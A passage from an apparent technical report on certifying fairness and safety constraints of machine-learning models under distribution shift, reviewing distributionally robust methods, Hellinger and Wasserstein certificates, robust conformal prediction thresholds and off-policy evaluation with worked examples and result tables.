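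Their algorithm is a game between a learner and an opponent. In each round, the opponent finds the weighting of the n training records and the pair of groups with the largest fairness gap, and the learner responds with a classifier that does better on them. The final model picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds. Mandal and colleagues prove that after on the order of n/ε² rounds, the demographic parity gap is at most 2ε for every weighting of the records.

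A guarantee this broad allows few useful decisions. One permitted weighting puts all of one group's weight on a single approved person and all of the other group's weight on a single rejected person, which gives a gap of 1. To keep the gap within 2ε for every weighting, the model must give any two people from different groups almost the same chance of approval. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves a related result that doesn't need such extreme weights. Except in degenerate cases, no non-trivial classifier satisfies exact demographic parity at two different sets of base rates. A useful certificate for parity over a broad set therefore needs a limit τ well above zero.

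Mandal and colleagues used a narrower set in their experiments than in the theorem. They held the group shares fixed and let each record's weight vary between 1 − c and 1 + c times its original value. They compared their model with three established fairness methods and ordinary logistic regression on four datasets of about 2,000 records each, including Adult and COMPAS. On most datasets, their model's fairness gap grew more slowly than the others' as c increased, but its accuracy on unweighted test data dropped by up to 5% to 10%. The theorem doesn't cover the models they tested, because they ran the inner game for only 5 rounds for demographic parity and 10 for equalized odds, far fewer than n/ε², which is about 500,000 for 1,250 training records and ε = 0.05.

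When this test is applied to demographic parity, the reweighting can raise or lower a group's approval rate a by at most c times the smaller of a and 1 − a. At c = 0.2, the gap between two groups that each have 50% approval can grow from zero to 0.20, while the gap between two groups with 10% approval can reach only 0.04. A slower rise in the gap therefore means that decisions vary less within each group, which helps explain the lost accuracy.

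### f-FERM and Dr. FERMI

*f-FERM* by Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2024) uses an f-divergence to measure unfairness, not to define a ball of distributions. The divergence compares the joint distribution of predictions and groups with the one they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a multiple of this divergence.

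One approach to handling shift draws a ball around the table of joint probabilities, which has one cell for each combination of prediction and group. The ball limits how far the cells can move, measured by an ℓp norm. For small shifts, the method replaces the worst case with a linear approximation. For larger shifts, it limits each cell separately and drops the requirement that the cells sum to one, which gives a formula for the worst case.

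The proofs concern the optimisation. Without shift, the algorithm converges to a stationary point even if it processes only one record at a time. At such a point, no small change in the parameters improves the objective. For small shifts, solving the approximate problem nearly solves the original. Neither result bounds the trained model's disparity in deployment.

Baharlouei and colleagues tested two versions of their method under distribution shift. They first flipped the recorded gender of up to 20% of people in the Adult training data and compared methods at 80% accuracy. Both versions had smaller parity gaps than earlier methods. They then trained on census data from California or Texas and tested the models in all 50 US states. The version for large shifts had the smallest gap, while the version for small shifts was more accurate.

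In *Dr. FERMI*, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) had earlier used a measure of dependence that equals, up to a constant, the χ² divergence between the same two distributions. They arrange the probabilities of predictions and groups in a matrix and centre a ball on its singular values, which summarise how strongly predictions and groups are related. If the measure's value on the training data is M and the ball is an L2 ball of radius b, the worst-case value is (√M + b)², so the robust penalty is as easy to compute as the ordinary one.

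They also state a theorem that, for any shift and any positive limit, some choice of b and of the penalty's weight keeps the demographic parity gap within the limit on the new population at deployment. The proof does not establish this, because it shows that a heavy penalty makes M small and then applies the same limit to the whole ball, although the worst case is never below b².

A simple example contradicts the theorem. Suppose 70% of each group repays in training and the model predicts repayment perfectly. This model has the lowest possible loss and no disparity, so it is the solution for every penalty and radius. If one group's repayment rate then falls to 50%, the model still predicts perfectly, but its parity gap grows to 20 percentage points.

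The measurements are more informative. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn trained on California with four groups defined by race and gender, and set every method's training gap to 0.02. The gap here is in equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates among people whose true outcome is positive. They report averages over the 50 states:

| Method | Average gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same fairness measure, without a ball | 0.051 | 70.2% |
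| Dr. FERMI with an L2 ball | 0.035 | 69.7% |
| Dr. FERMI with an L2 ball and CVaR for the loss | 0.043 | 70.3% |

The ball reduced the average gap by about a third and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Even the best average gap was well above the 0.02 that the models had met in training, so a developer with a limit of 0.02 would have exceeded it in at least some states.

A more recent experiment also supports this kind of training. *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning* (2026) trains with superquantiles, another name for CVaR, and then changes the class proportions in the test data. Relative to accuracy, fairness varied less than with ordinary training or a standard compromise between fairness and accuracy.

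### From a trained model to a certificate

All of these methods train a model against an ambiguity set. They lower the model's estimated worst case, but they do not compare a bound with τ and cannot return "no solution found" when the model is not good enough. A certificate starts from a finished model, regardless of how the developer trained it.

To certify a failure rate, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on p from held-out cases and uses it in place of p in the worst-case formula above. The worst case rises with p, so if the confidence bound is correct, the result is an upper bound on the failure rate under every distribution in the ball around P. With 100 failures in 2,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.7% on p. The χ² formula with ρ = 0.1 then gives a certificate of 16.2%, compared with 11.9% if p were known to be 5%. The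 same calculation also gives robust thresholds for prediction sets, which the section on failure rates discusses.

Training against the ball remains useful because, like the penalty in Shifty's training stage, it can make the model more likely to pass.

### Absent people and small groups

Reweighting cannot create cases that never occur in the training distribution. If a hospital's data come from a population without children, no distribution in a χ² or Kullback-Leibler ball around it includes children, however large the radius. In the digit experiment, the training data had no typed digits, and the robust method lowered the error on them only from 17.4% to 16.8%. On typed sixes, the error rose from 35.6% to 38.4%.

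Duchi and Namkoong accept that their f-divergence sets exclude new kinds of cases. Wasserstein balls, which let cases move a limited distance instead of only reweighting them, can include such cases, but Duchi and Namkoong argue that tractable versions exist only under restrictive conditions and are still hard to compute. The f-divergence problem, by contrast, can be solved efficiently even for large datasets. Its set also covers groups that are rare but present in the data, because it includes distributions that give those groups more weight.

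Total variation partly solves this problem, because its usual definition also applies when Q contains new cases. If up to 10% of the deployment population is new and the rest matches P, the distance is at most 0.1. The bound μ + 0.1 still holds, because it allows for the greatest possible harm to that 10%.

Constraints on particular groups are a more serious difficulty for fairness because reweighting only one group uses up little of the radius. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 18% of the women with a negative outcome, against a limit of 20%, and those women made up 30% of the population. By the χ² formula, the linear form of that constraint holds only up to ρ = 0.0008, compared with 0.0027 if the same rate and limit applied to the whole population.

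For small groups, the ball may permit any failure rate. Removing a fraction a of the population and scaling up the rest gives a χ² divergence of a/(1 − a), so a radius of 0.1 allows the removal of up to 9.1% of the population. If a group makes up 9% of the population and the model fails on 5% of its members, the ball contains a population where only the members it fails on remain in the group, and the group's failure rate is 100%. The same would be true if the model failed on only one member in a thousand, so no certificate at this radius can be used to tell a good model from a bad one for that group.

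## The case for limiting the shift group by group

Shifty allows each group's share of the population to change but assumes that nothing changes within a group. An f-divergence ball doesn't need that assumption, but it includes populations in which the whole shift occurs in one small group. An intermediate set keeps the known groups and allows a bounded change within each.

Limiting the shift group by group helps small groups most, because a ball around the whole population may permit any failure rate in them. If a χ² limit of 0.1 applies to a group's own distribution instead, a failure rate of 5% can rise to at most 11.9%, whatever the group's size. The groups' shares of the population can change freely, because they do not affect the rate within a group. However, the developer must record who belongs to which group and justify a limit for each one.

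### Splitting the Hellinger distance into cells

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, divide the population into cells, one for each combination of group and true outcome. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance. For distributions with densities p and q,

H(P, Q)² = ½ ∫ (√p(z) − √q(z))² dz.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. The radius ρ limits H itself, so ρ = 0.1 here corresponds to 0.02 for the squared Hellinger divergence in the previous section's table.

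Expanding the square shows that 1 − H² is the integral of √(pq), which measures how much the distributions overlap. That integral is a sum over cells. If cell i has the share p_i in training and q_i in deployment, and H_i is the distance between its contents before and after the shift, then

1 − H(P, Q)² = Σ_i √(p_i q_i) · (1 − H_i²).

The factor √(p_i q_i) reflects the change in the cell's share, and H_i measures the change in the distribution within the cell. Limiting the distance between two distributions therefore means limiting a few numbers per cell.

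### Loss on populations with equal base rates

Kang and colleagues certify the model's average loss rather than a disparity, and only on the distributions Q in the ball for which every group has the same base rates. They argue that training data are often biased by how they were collected, so a model's performance on a population without base-rate differences indicates how fair it is. With equal base rates, a model can also satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds at the same time.

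In such a population the share of a cell is a product, k_g·r_y, where k_g is the share of group g and r_y the share of outcome y. If only the cells' proportions change, the average loss E_gy inside each cell stays as it was in training. The certificate is then the largest value of

Σ k_g r_y E_gy  subject to  Σ √(p_gy k_g r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²,

where the k_g sum to 1 and so do the r_y.

Take a lender's model with these error rates:

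| Cell | Share in training | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repays | 40% | 5% |
| Group 0, defaults | 10% | 20% |
| Group 1, repays | 30% | 10% |
| Group 1, defaults | 20% | 30% |

The overall error rate is 13%. Repayment rates are 80% and 60% in the two groups, and the nearest population with equal base rates is at a Hellinger distance of 0.078. At any smaller radius the set is empty, so there is no certificate. At a radius of 0.2, the worst population has 62% of its people in group 1 and a default rate of 53% in each group, which gives a certificate of 17.8%.

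Kang and colleagues state that this program is convex. The permitted shares form a convex set, but the objective multiplies k by r, so it can have several local maxima. A standard solver may stop at one below the global maximum. With two groups and two outcomes, only two numbers are free, so a developer can search the whole range.

A certificate that covers only populations with equal base rates does not limit the parity gap in the population that the lender already has. The lender's model approves 80% of group 0 and 66% of group 1 in the training population, a gap of 14 percentage points. On any population with equal base rates and the same cell contents, the gap is at most 10 points.

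Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate in every cell is at most ε, then the gaps for the usual constraints, demographic parity and equalized odds, are also at most ε on a population with equal base rates. But their programs bound the average error, and an average of 17.8% can include a cell with an error rate of 30%, as the example shows. A developer who wants to limit the gaps this way has to bound the error rate in each cell.

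### When the contents of the cells change too

If the distribution of people within a cell may also change, the certificate requires the worst-case loss of each cell at distance H_i. Kang and colleagues get this loss from an earlier bound that uses only the mean, variance and maximum of the loss in that cell. The remaining problem is not convex, because it multiplies the unknown shares by the unknown worst-case losses.

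Kang and colleagues solve this problem by dividing the possible values of k and r into a grid of small squares. Inside each square, the algorithm rounds the shares in whichever direction raises the bound, then solves a convex program to find how much of the permitted distance each cell uses. The largest result over all squares is the certificate. With two groups, two outcomes and the step of 0.005 that they used, there are at most 40,000 squares. The amount of computation does not depend on the size of the model, since only the statistics of each cell enter the calculation. To allow for a finite sample, Kang and colleagues add confidence intervals for these statistics. A later section covers this adjustment.

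Unlike χ² and Kullback-Leibler balls, a Hellinger ball can include distributions with people who resemble no one in the training data, because the Hellinger distance stays below 1 as long as the training and shifted distributions overlap.

### Tests of the Hellinger certificates

Kang and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, and health insurance and law school records. For each dataset, they generated 30,000 random populations with equal base rates and compared the model's losses with the certificate. When only the proportions of the cells changed, the highest loss among the generated populations came close to the certificate. When the contents of the cells changed too, the populations included artificial cases that did not occur in training, and the certificate was further above the observed losses. Random draws rarely find the worst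 case in such a large set, so this gap may partly be due to the search missing worse populations.

Kang and colleagues' figures for Adult, where the model's overall error was 14.8%, allow a sharper check. The last column below is this report's own calculation, which applies the previous section's formula for harms of 0 or 1 to the whole Hellinger ball, with no groups and no condition on base rates.

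| Hellinger radius | Certificate, only proportions change | Certificate, contents change too | Worst case in the whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 27.4% | 26.1% |
| 0.2 | 24.3% | 41.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.3 | 29.7% | 55.9% | 53.7% |
| 0.4 | 34.9% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 82.8% | 80.8% |

Populations with equal base rates are a subset of the ball, so their worst case cannot exceed the value in the last column. The certificate for changed contents is one to two percentage points above that value, so it is looser than a one-line calculation that ignores the groups. Kang and colleagues attribute the looseness to the bound within each cell, but that bound is exact for classification error, so the excess probably comes from rounding on the grid.

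The same certificate is also nearly the same for a fair model and an unfair one. Kang and colleagues compared the Adult model with a hypothetical model whose error is 14.8% in every cell. If only the cells' proportions change, the hypothetical model's certificate stays at 14.8% for every radius, while the real model's rises to 39.7%. If the data within the cells can also change, the two certificates at a radius of 0.5 are 82.4% and 82.8%.

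The cells help so little in the second case because they share a single radius, and the whole shift can occur in one cell. If that cell holds 5% of the population and ρ is 0.1, H_i can reach √(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.45, enough to raise the cell's error rate from 5% to 58%. Further constraints reduce the problem. Kang and colleagues limited how unequal group sizes may become, and the certified bounds fell as that limit tightened.

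They also compared their method with WRM, an earlier certificate based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the mass of one distribution must move to turn it into another. The data were two synthetic Gaussian clouds of points. Moving every point by one unit gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 and a Hellinger distance of 0.34, so such moves can be measured on both scales. The Hellinger certificate was much lower and remained informative for large shifts. Part of its advantage comes from covering only populations with equal base rates. Matching the scales for these moves also doesn't make the two balls contain the same distributions, so the test does not show that one distance is better in general.

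### A separate limit for each group

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) sets a separate limit B_g on each group's shift, so a shift in one group does not reduce the shift allowed in another. It also bounds the disparity itself, for populations with any base rates.

For demographic parity under covariate shift, B_g limits the χ² divergence between the group's old and new feature distributions. Let β_g be the group's approval rate in training. An approval is a variable that takes the values 0 and 1, with variance β_g(1 − β_g), so by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument of the previous section the group's approval rate can move by at most √(β_g(1 − β_g)·B_g). For two groups, the parity gap therefore satisfies

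gap under Q ≤ gap under P + Σ_g √( β_g(1 − β_g) · B_g ).

A group with an approval rate of 0.5 and a shift limit of 0.1 adds √(0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16 to the bound. Two such groups add 0.32. At an approval rate of 0.1, each group adds only 0.09 because the variance is lower.

These numbers are large compared with the limits that fairness constraints usually set. Suppose both groups have an approval rate of 0.5 and τ is 0.05. The certificate then passes only if B_g is at most 0.0025 in each group. Under that limit, if half of a group has some characteristic, that share must stay between 47.5% and 52.5%.

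Chen and colleagues assume covariate shift, but their parity bound also holds when the relationship between features and outcomes changes, because the model decides from features and group alone. The assumption matters for equality of opportunity, which depends on the true outcomes. Chen and colleagues bound the rates it compares with a geometric argument and concede that the resulting formula is not easy to interpret.

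### Limits on base rates

Label shift leaves equalized odds intact, so only the parity gap needs a bound. Chen and colleagues let B_g be the largest change in the base rate of group g. For two groups,

gap under Q ≤ gap under P + Σ_g B_g · |TPR_g − FPR_g|,

where TPR_g and FPR_g are the approval rates among the group's members with positive and negative outcomes.

The earlier lender approves 90% of good payers and 20% of defaulters, so each percentage point of change in a group's repayment rate moves its approval rate by 0.7 points. If the repayment rate may change by 20 points in one group, the bound grows by 14 points, the same as the gap that opened in the closed-factory example. For a model that predicts perfectly, the factor rises from 0.7 to 1. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee that fairness will carry over.

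Chen and colleagues' bound treats a rise in a group's repayment rate the same as a fall. If both groups' rates may change by 20 points, the bound allows the gap between the groups to grow by 28 points, which happens when one rate rises and the other falls. In a recession both would probably fall. If a lender can rule out a rise, the gap can grow by at most 14 points. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a population that responds to a lender's decisions. The bound agreed closely with the simulated disparity when the groups' approval rates moved in opposite directions, and was too high when they moved together.

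*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* gives a formula for the exact change in the parity gap when the base rates are known, because a group's approval rate is linear in its base rate. A developer who has only an interval for each base rate therefore needs to check only the endpoints of those intervals. In experiments on synthetic data, the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2 as the base rates moved, as the formula predicted, while the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 however far they moved.

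The same work proposes a repair algorithm that estimates each group's new base rate from unlabelled deployment cases and sets new approval thresholds. On the Adult dataset with moderately changed base rates, this reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 but also lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In the synthetic test, equalizing approval rates raised the equalized odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15. Because the algorithm needs deployment data, it can't support a certificate that the developer needs before deployment.

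### The census test

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on real population changes, which neither the Shifty experiments nor those of Kang and colleagues did. They used 1,599,229 records from the American Community Survey, from all fifty US states and the years 2014 to 2018. Linear classifiers predicted from ten features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Chen and colleagues set separate thresholds for the two groups, women and men, and repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds.

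They first tested whether the data looked more like covariate shift or label shift. Four features (class of worker, weekly hours, sex and race) were much more likely than income to have shifted between states. Income was more likely than any feature to have shifted within a state over time. So they applied the covariate-shift bounds to models trained in one state and used in another, and the label-shift bound to models trained on 2014 data and used in 2018.

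For shifts over time, the label-shift bound for parity exceeded the real change in the gap but was within the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the bound for equality of opportunity exceeded the real disparity and was tighter for accurate classifiers, but the bound for parity was useful only for some thresholds.

The data satisfied each assumption only approximately, so the label-shift and equality-of-opportunity bounds had no strict guarantee in this test. Chen and colleagues also note that their bounds for covariate and label shift can't simply be added when both occur, because that would require knowing the distribution after the first shift and before the second. A developer in 2014 would also have had to choose each B_g without the 2018 data. The test supports the form of the bounds, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone could have set their size in advance.

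Separate balls can also be used in training. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, draw a Wasserstein ball around each group's data. Their ambiguity set contains every mixture of distributions from these balls. Because the loss of a mixture is an average, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest worst-case loss. For neural networks, they replace the fixed radius with a penalty on the distance that cases move, and search for the worst cases by gradient ascent. That search can miss the maximum, so the loss it finds may be too low to serve as a certificate.

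### Limits on named mechanisms

A bound on a divergence limits how much a distribution changes, whatever the cause, but some developers know more about the cause. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease from age, a laboratory test result and whether a doctor ordered the test. Doctors order tests more often for sick patients, so the order itself helps predict disease, and the model may fail at a hospital with a different testing policy.

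Thams and colleagues write the distribution as a product of conditional distributions, one for each variable given its causes. The user chooses which of these may change, and the rest stay fixed. In their medical simulation, only the probability of a test given the patient's condition may change. A parameter vector u shifts the log-odds of that probability, and the ambiguity set contains every shift with u inside a chosen bound. Doctors initially test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises these figures to 50% and 88%, and a hospital can judge whether a change of that size is plausible.

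They contrast this with sets that contain every sufficiently large subpopulation, applied to the same testing decision. If the permitted fraction is below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. This case would determine the certificate even though no hospital would test this way.

Each shifted distribution is a reweighting of the training data, so the model's loss under it can be estimated with importance weights. The estimate becomes unstable when the weights are large, and finding the u with the highest loss is a hard non-convex problem. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss around the training distribution by a quadratic function of u, because efficient algorithms can find the exact maximum of a quadratic over a ball. In the testing example, the slope of this quadratic at the training distribution is the covariance between the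 model's loss and the decision to test, calculated among patients with the same condition.

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that recognises gender in generated images of faces. The shifts were defined by 31 parameters and changed how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred together with sex and age. The worst shift the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and it was more harmful than the one found using importance weights in 96% of simulations. When the bound on the shift was four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points.

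The quadratic estimate can lie below the true loss, so it is not a certificate. For the face classifier it was conservative, with an average predicted accuracy of 86.3%, but this is not guaranteed elsewhere. Thams and colleagues bound the error of the approximation for a simple shift in one variable. The bound grows with the square of the shift and depends on how the loss behaves in the shifted populations, which the developer has not observed. They also warn of false confidence if the named mechanisms leave out a change that occurs in practice. The method does accept any quantity that has a value for each case, so it could use (H − τ)·1_E, the linear form of a conditional constraint, in place of the loss.

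The minimum size of such a set depends on what the developer knows. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies bounded shifts in causal models and notes that a developer who has the features of the deployment population can use them to compute the bound on the shift.

*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) extends the approach from predictions to policies that choose an action for each person. It describes every uncertain variable by an equation that adds up the effects of its causes, and gives each coefficient an interval. The intervals come from fitting the equations separately to parts of the data, such as different cities, and taking the smallest and largest values of each coefficient. An optimiser then finds the worst outcome over all the intervals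 at once.

They compared this with Kullback-Leibler balls on synthetic data and on a Michigan experiment on ways to encourage voting. Their estimates of the worst-case outcome were closer to the truth on both. For the Michigan data, they took the truth to be the result in the worst observed city, so an estimate close to it may still be too optimistic for a city outside the data. When they used the sets to choose a policy for the Michigan voters, the causal model did not improve on the Kullback-Leibler balls.

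Avery and colleagues name a misspecified model as the main limitation. When they replaced some of the causes in the equations with wrong ones, the errors in the worst-case estimates varied more, because some replacements hardly mattered and others badly distorted the result.

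## Failure rates, safety thresholds and policies under shift

A safety constraint usually limits a single quantity, such as the probability of a failure, the chance that a risk score exceeds a threshold, or the average harm that a policy causes. This avoids the differences between conditional rates that complicate fairness certificates. The same ambiguity sets apply to all of these quantities, but safety limits are often much stricter than fairness limits, which leaves less room for shift.

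### Rare failures

The classifier is allowed to miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. If the distribution doesn't shift, a developer with δ = 0.05 can certify it on 2,995 malignant cases, provided it misses none of them. A model with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of missing none.

If the mix of malignant cases can change within a χ² ball of radius ρ = 0.1, the worst-case miss rate is p + √(ρp(1 − p)), where p is the miss rate in the training population. To keep the worst case within 0.1%, p must be below about 1 in 100,000, and certifying that takes some 306,000 cases without a miss. A total variation ball adds its whole radius to the miss rate, so even a model that misses no cases in the training population exceeds the 0.1% limit if the radius is above 0.001.

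### Thresholds that survive reweighting

Many systems have a threshold that the developer can adjust until the failure rate is low enough. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to choose such a threshold, q, for a score that measures how badly a prediction fits the truth. The score could be the distance between a car's predicted and actual positions, or 1 minus the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label. The method chooses q so that a new case's score exceeds it with probability at most τ. All labels or positions with scores up to q form a prediction set, which contains the truth with probability at least 1 − τ. A diagnostic tool could refer every patient whose prediction set includes a malignant diagnosis.

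This guarantee assumes that new cases come from P. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, reweighted the test cases of nine regression datasets along the direction in which the features varied most. Even under small shifts, intervals built to contain the truth 95% of the time often fell short, sometimes by a lot. Their robust threshold protects against every distribution in an f-divergence ball, and its derivation has four steps:

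1. Replace each case by its score. This can't increase an f-divergence, so if Q is within ρ of P, the two score distributions are also within ρ of each other.
2. Fix a threshold q. A score either exceeds it or doesn't, so the worst-case formula for failure rates applies. If a share p of scores exceeds q under P, the share under Q is at most p + √(ρp(1 − p)) for a χ² ball.
3. Find the largest p for which this worst case is still within τ. With τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, it is 3.9%.
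4. Set q to the score that only 3.9% of cases exceed, which is the 96.1% quantile. The ordinary method would use the 90% quantile.

With 1,000 held-out cases and a small correction for the finite sample, the threshold is the 963rd lowest score, compared with the 901st under the ordinary method. The 96.1% level depends only on τ and the ball, not on the distribution of the scores. The guarantee weakens gradually if the developer underestimates the shift. If the true divergence is 0.2, up to about 12.5% of scores can exceed the threshold, instead of the intended 10%.

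Cauchois and colleagues require f to grow faster than linearly, which allows χ² and Kullback-Leibler but excludes total variation and squared Hellinger. Their ball does not distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the outcomes given the inputs. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats the two separately to make the method more efficient.

### Raising the level or adding a margin

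The probability in a standard conformal guarantee covers the held-out sample and the new case together. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a threshold that is too low for every later case. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, ask for a stronger guarantee of the Seldonian kind: with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the threshold must keep the share of higher scores within τ. They first compare two ways to achieve this when there is no shift. With n held-out scores, the thresholds are

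- conformal prediction: the quantile at level 1 − τ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )
- Wasserstein robustness: the quantile at level 1 − τ, plus a margin r.

The first raises the quantile's level, and the second adds a margin to its value. The margin comes from a ball around P_n in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which contains every distribution reachable by moving each score by at most r. If the scores lie in a bounded interval and their density is at least m throughout, the ball contains P with probability 1 − δ when r = (1/m)·√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

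Where the density of the scores is f, raising the level by a small amount e raises the threshold by about e/f. The conformal correction depends on the density only near the quantile it needs. The certified Wasserstein margin has to use the lowest density anywhere, m, so in large samples it is always the larger correction. Developers rarely know m, and for unbounded scores no positive m exists. In practice they tune r, which loses the guarantee for P.

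Conformal prediction is weak in small samples, where its threshold can be infinite. With τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula above needs at least 170 scores to give a finite threshold. An exact binomial calculation reduces this minimum to 29. The Wasserstein threshold is always finite but not always useful. For a single score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the certified margin is 1.36, which is larger than the whole range.

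Long and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. A classifier assigned ImageNet photographs to 1,000 labels, a language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and a simple rule predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later. Each trial used 1,000 held-out cases, with τ = δ = 0.1. The percentage in the table is the share of trials in which the prediction sets contained the truth at least 90% of the time. This share should be at least 90%. The second figure is the average size of the set, or its radius for vehicles.

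| Threshold | Photographs | Questions | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 54.7%, 1.8 labels | 55.7%, 1.8 options | 55.4%, 24.0 m |
| Raised level, exact binomial | 90.4%, 2.0 labels | 89.1%, 1.8 options | 89.0%, 24.8 m |
| Raised level, formula above | 100%, 2.7 labels | 100%, 2.0 options | 100%, 26.8 m |
| Added margin, tuned | 96.5%, 63.1 labels | 95.5%, 2.4 options | 100%, 26.9 m |

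The ordinary method's prediction sets contained the true answer about 90% of the time on average, but only a little over half of the samples gave a threshold that reached 90%. The exact method has no slack, so small deviations around 90% are expected. The added margin did badly on photographs because their scores cannot exceed 1. In 6% of trials, the margin pushed the threshold above 1, so the prediction set included all 1,000 labels. The threshold also passed 1 in 16% of trials on questions. Distances have no upper limit, and for them the margin matched the raised level.

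### Letting a few cases move anywhere

A camera in a new location may blur every image slightly and also record a few scenes unlike any in the sample. An ∞-Wasserstein ball covers the blur but excludes the new scenes unless its radius r is very large. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a set that covers both. Every case may move by up to r, and a share ρ of cases may then move anywhere. The set is a total variation ball when r = 0 and an ∞-Wasserstein ball when ρ = 0.

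If S is the score, the worst-case probability of exceeding q is

P(S > q − r) + ρ.

The set suits yes-or-no failures because a case counts as one failure no matter how far its score exceeds the threshold. The share ρ of cases that can move anywhere therefore adds at most ρ to the failure rate. Under the same set, an average harm with no upper limit could become infinite. To keep the failure rate within τ, the developer combines the two corrections above and sets the threshold at the 1 − τ + ρ quantile of the scores plus r. This requires ρ to be smaller than τ.

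Aolaritei and colleagues define the shift on the data and translate it to the scores. If the score changes at most k times as fast as the input, moving the data by r moves the score by at most kr. Long and colleagues set r and ρ directly on the scores, so a user has to anticipate how much the scores will change, which is harder to picture than a change in the images.

They tested the thresholds under shift in two of the tasks (the questions had no shifted version). For photographs, the held-out images were clean and the test images had mild motion blur. For vehicles, the vehicle was driving straight in the held-out cases and turning in the test cases. The columns show the same quantities as before, except that the number of labels is a median.

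| Threshold | Blurred photographs | Turning vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 1.5%, 1.8 labels | 0%, 20.3 m |
| ∞-Wasserstein shift, raised level | 100%, 4.4 labels | 96.6%, 31.1 m |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, average guarantee only | 74.5%, 2.5 labels | 65.7%, 30.2 m |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, raised level | 100%, 6.8 labels | 100%, 36.7 m |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, added margin | 98.0%, 10.7 labels | 99.9%, 33.1 m |

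Prediction sets built with the ordinary threshold contained the true position of only 66.9% of turning vehicles. But moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the prediction errors, so an obvious change of setting may not shift the score much. On blurred photographs, the added margin again failed badly, and the set included all 1,000 labels in 34% of trials.

For the photographs, Long and colleagues chose r = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02 so that the average guarantee would hold at the mildest severity of corruption. The table reports results at that severity, so it doesn't show that a user could have chosen these values in advance. With the same values, the raised level met its guarantee at the two mildest of the five severities and deteriorated at the more severe ones.

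### Planning around moving obstacles

A planner can use prediction sets as areas to avoid. In *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles whose behaviour changes between environments. The car measures the obstacles' average sideways speed, and a generative model produces synthetic prediction errors for that speed. Conformal prediction turns these errors into regions around the predicted paths. The planner widens the regions by an ∞-Wasserstein margin, in case the synthetic errors differ from the real ones, and picks a route that avoids them.

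Rahaman and colleagues prove that the car avoids collisions with probability at least 1 − τ if the margin covers the true difference and the planner finds a permissible route at every step. In tests on ten environments, a car that planned only once, with regions based on fixed data, often violated the safety distance. Using synthetic errors without the margin also led to violations. With the margin, the regions reached their 90% target in every environment and the car was almost always safe. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even for cars with unreliable regions, so an accident need not follow when the prediction set fails.

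Rahaman and colleagues estimate the margin from a few observations of the new environment or of similar ones. Another way to calculate it is to start from a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is a root-mean-square move. This distance can be small even if a few errors move very far, so bounding it does not by itself limit the ∞-Wasserstein distance. The bound is better suited to a Lévy-Prokhorov set, because if the root-mean-square move is at most e, no more than a share (e/r)² of the errors can move farther than r.

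### Judging a new policy from old records

A policy chooses an action in each case, so the records of an old policy don't directly show what a new one would do. If the records include the old policy's probability for each action, the developer can estimate the new policy's average harm on P with the same weights as in *Conformal Policy Control*. The weight v is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's.

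A change in the population calls for a second reweighting, this time with unknown weights. For a Kullback-Leibler ball, the policy weights go inside the dual formula for the worst-case mean:

min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ·ln 𝔼_P[ v·exp(H/λ) ].

The weight v stays outside the exponential because the developer knows how the two policies differ, and that difference should not count toward the radius.

Suppose a hospital has given a drug to a random 20% of 10,000 patients and is considering giving it to everyone. Treated patients get a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 0. If 5% of the treated patients had a serious side effect, the new policy's estimated rate is 5%, and the worst case over a ball of radius 0.1 is 17.3%. The weighted harms range from 0 to 5, so accounting for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 adds 6.1 percentage points to the estimate and raises the certificate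 to 27.4%.

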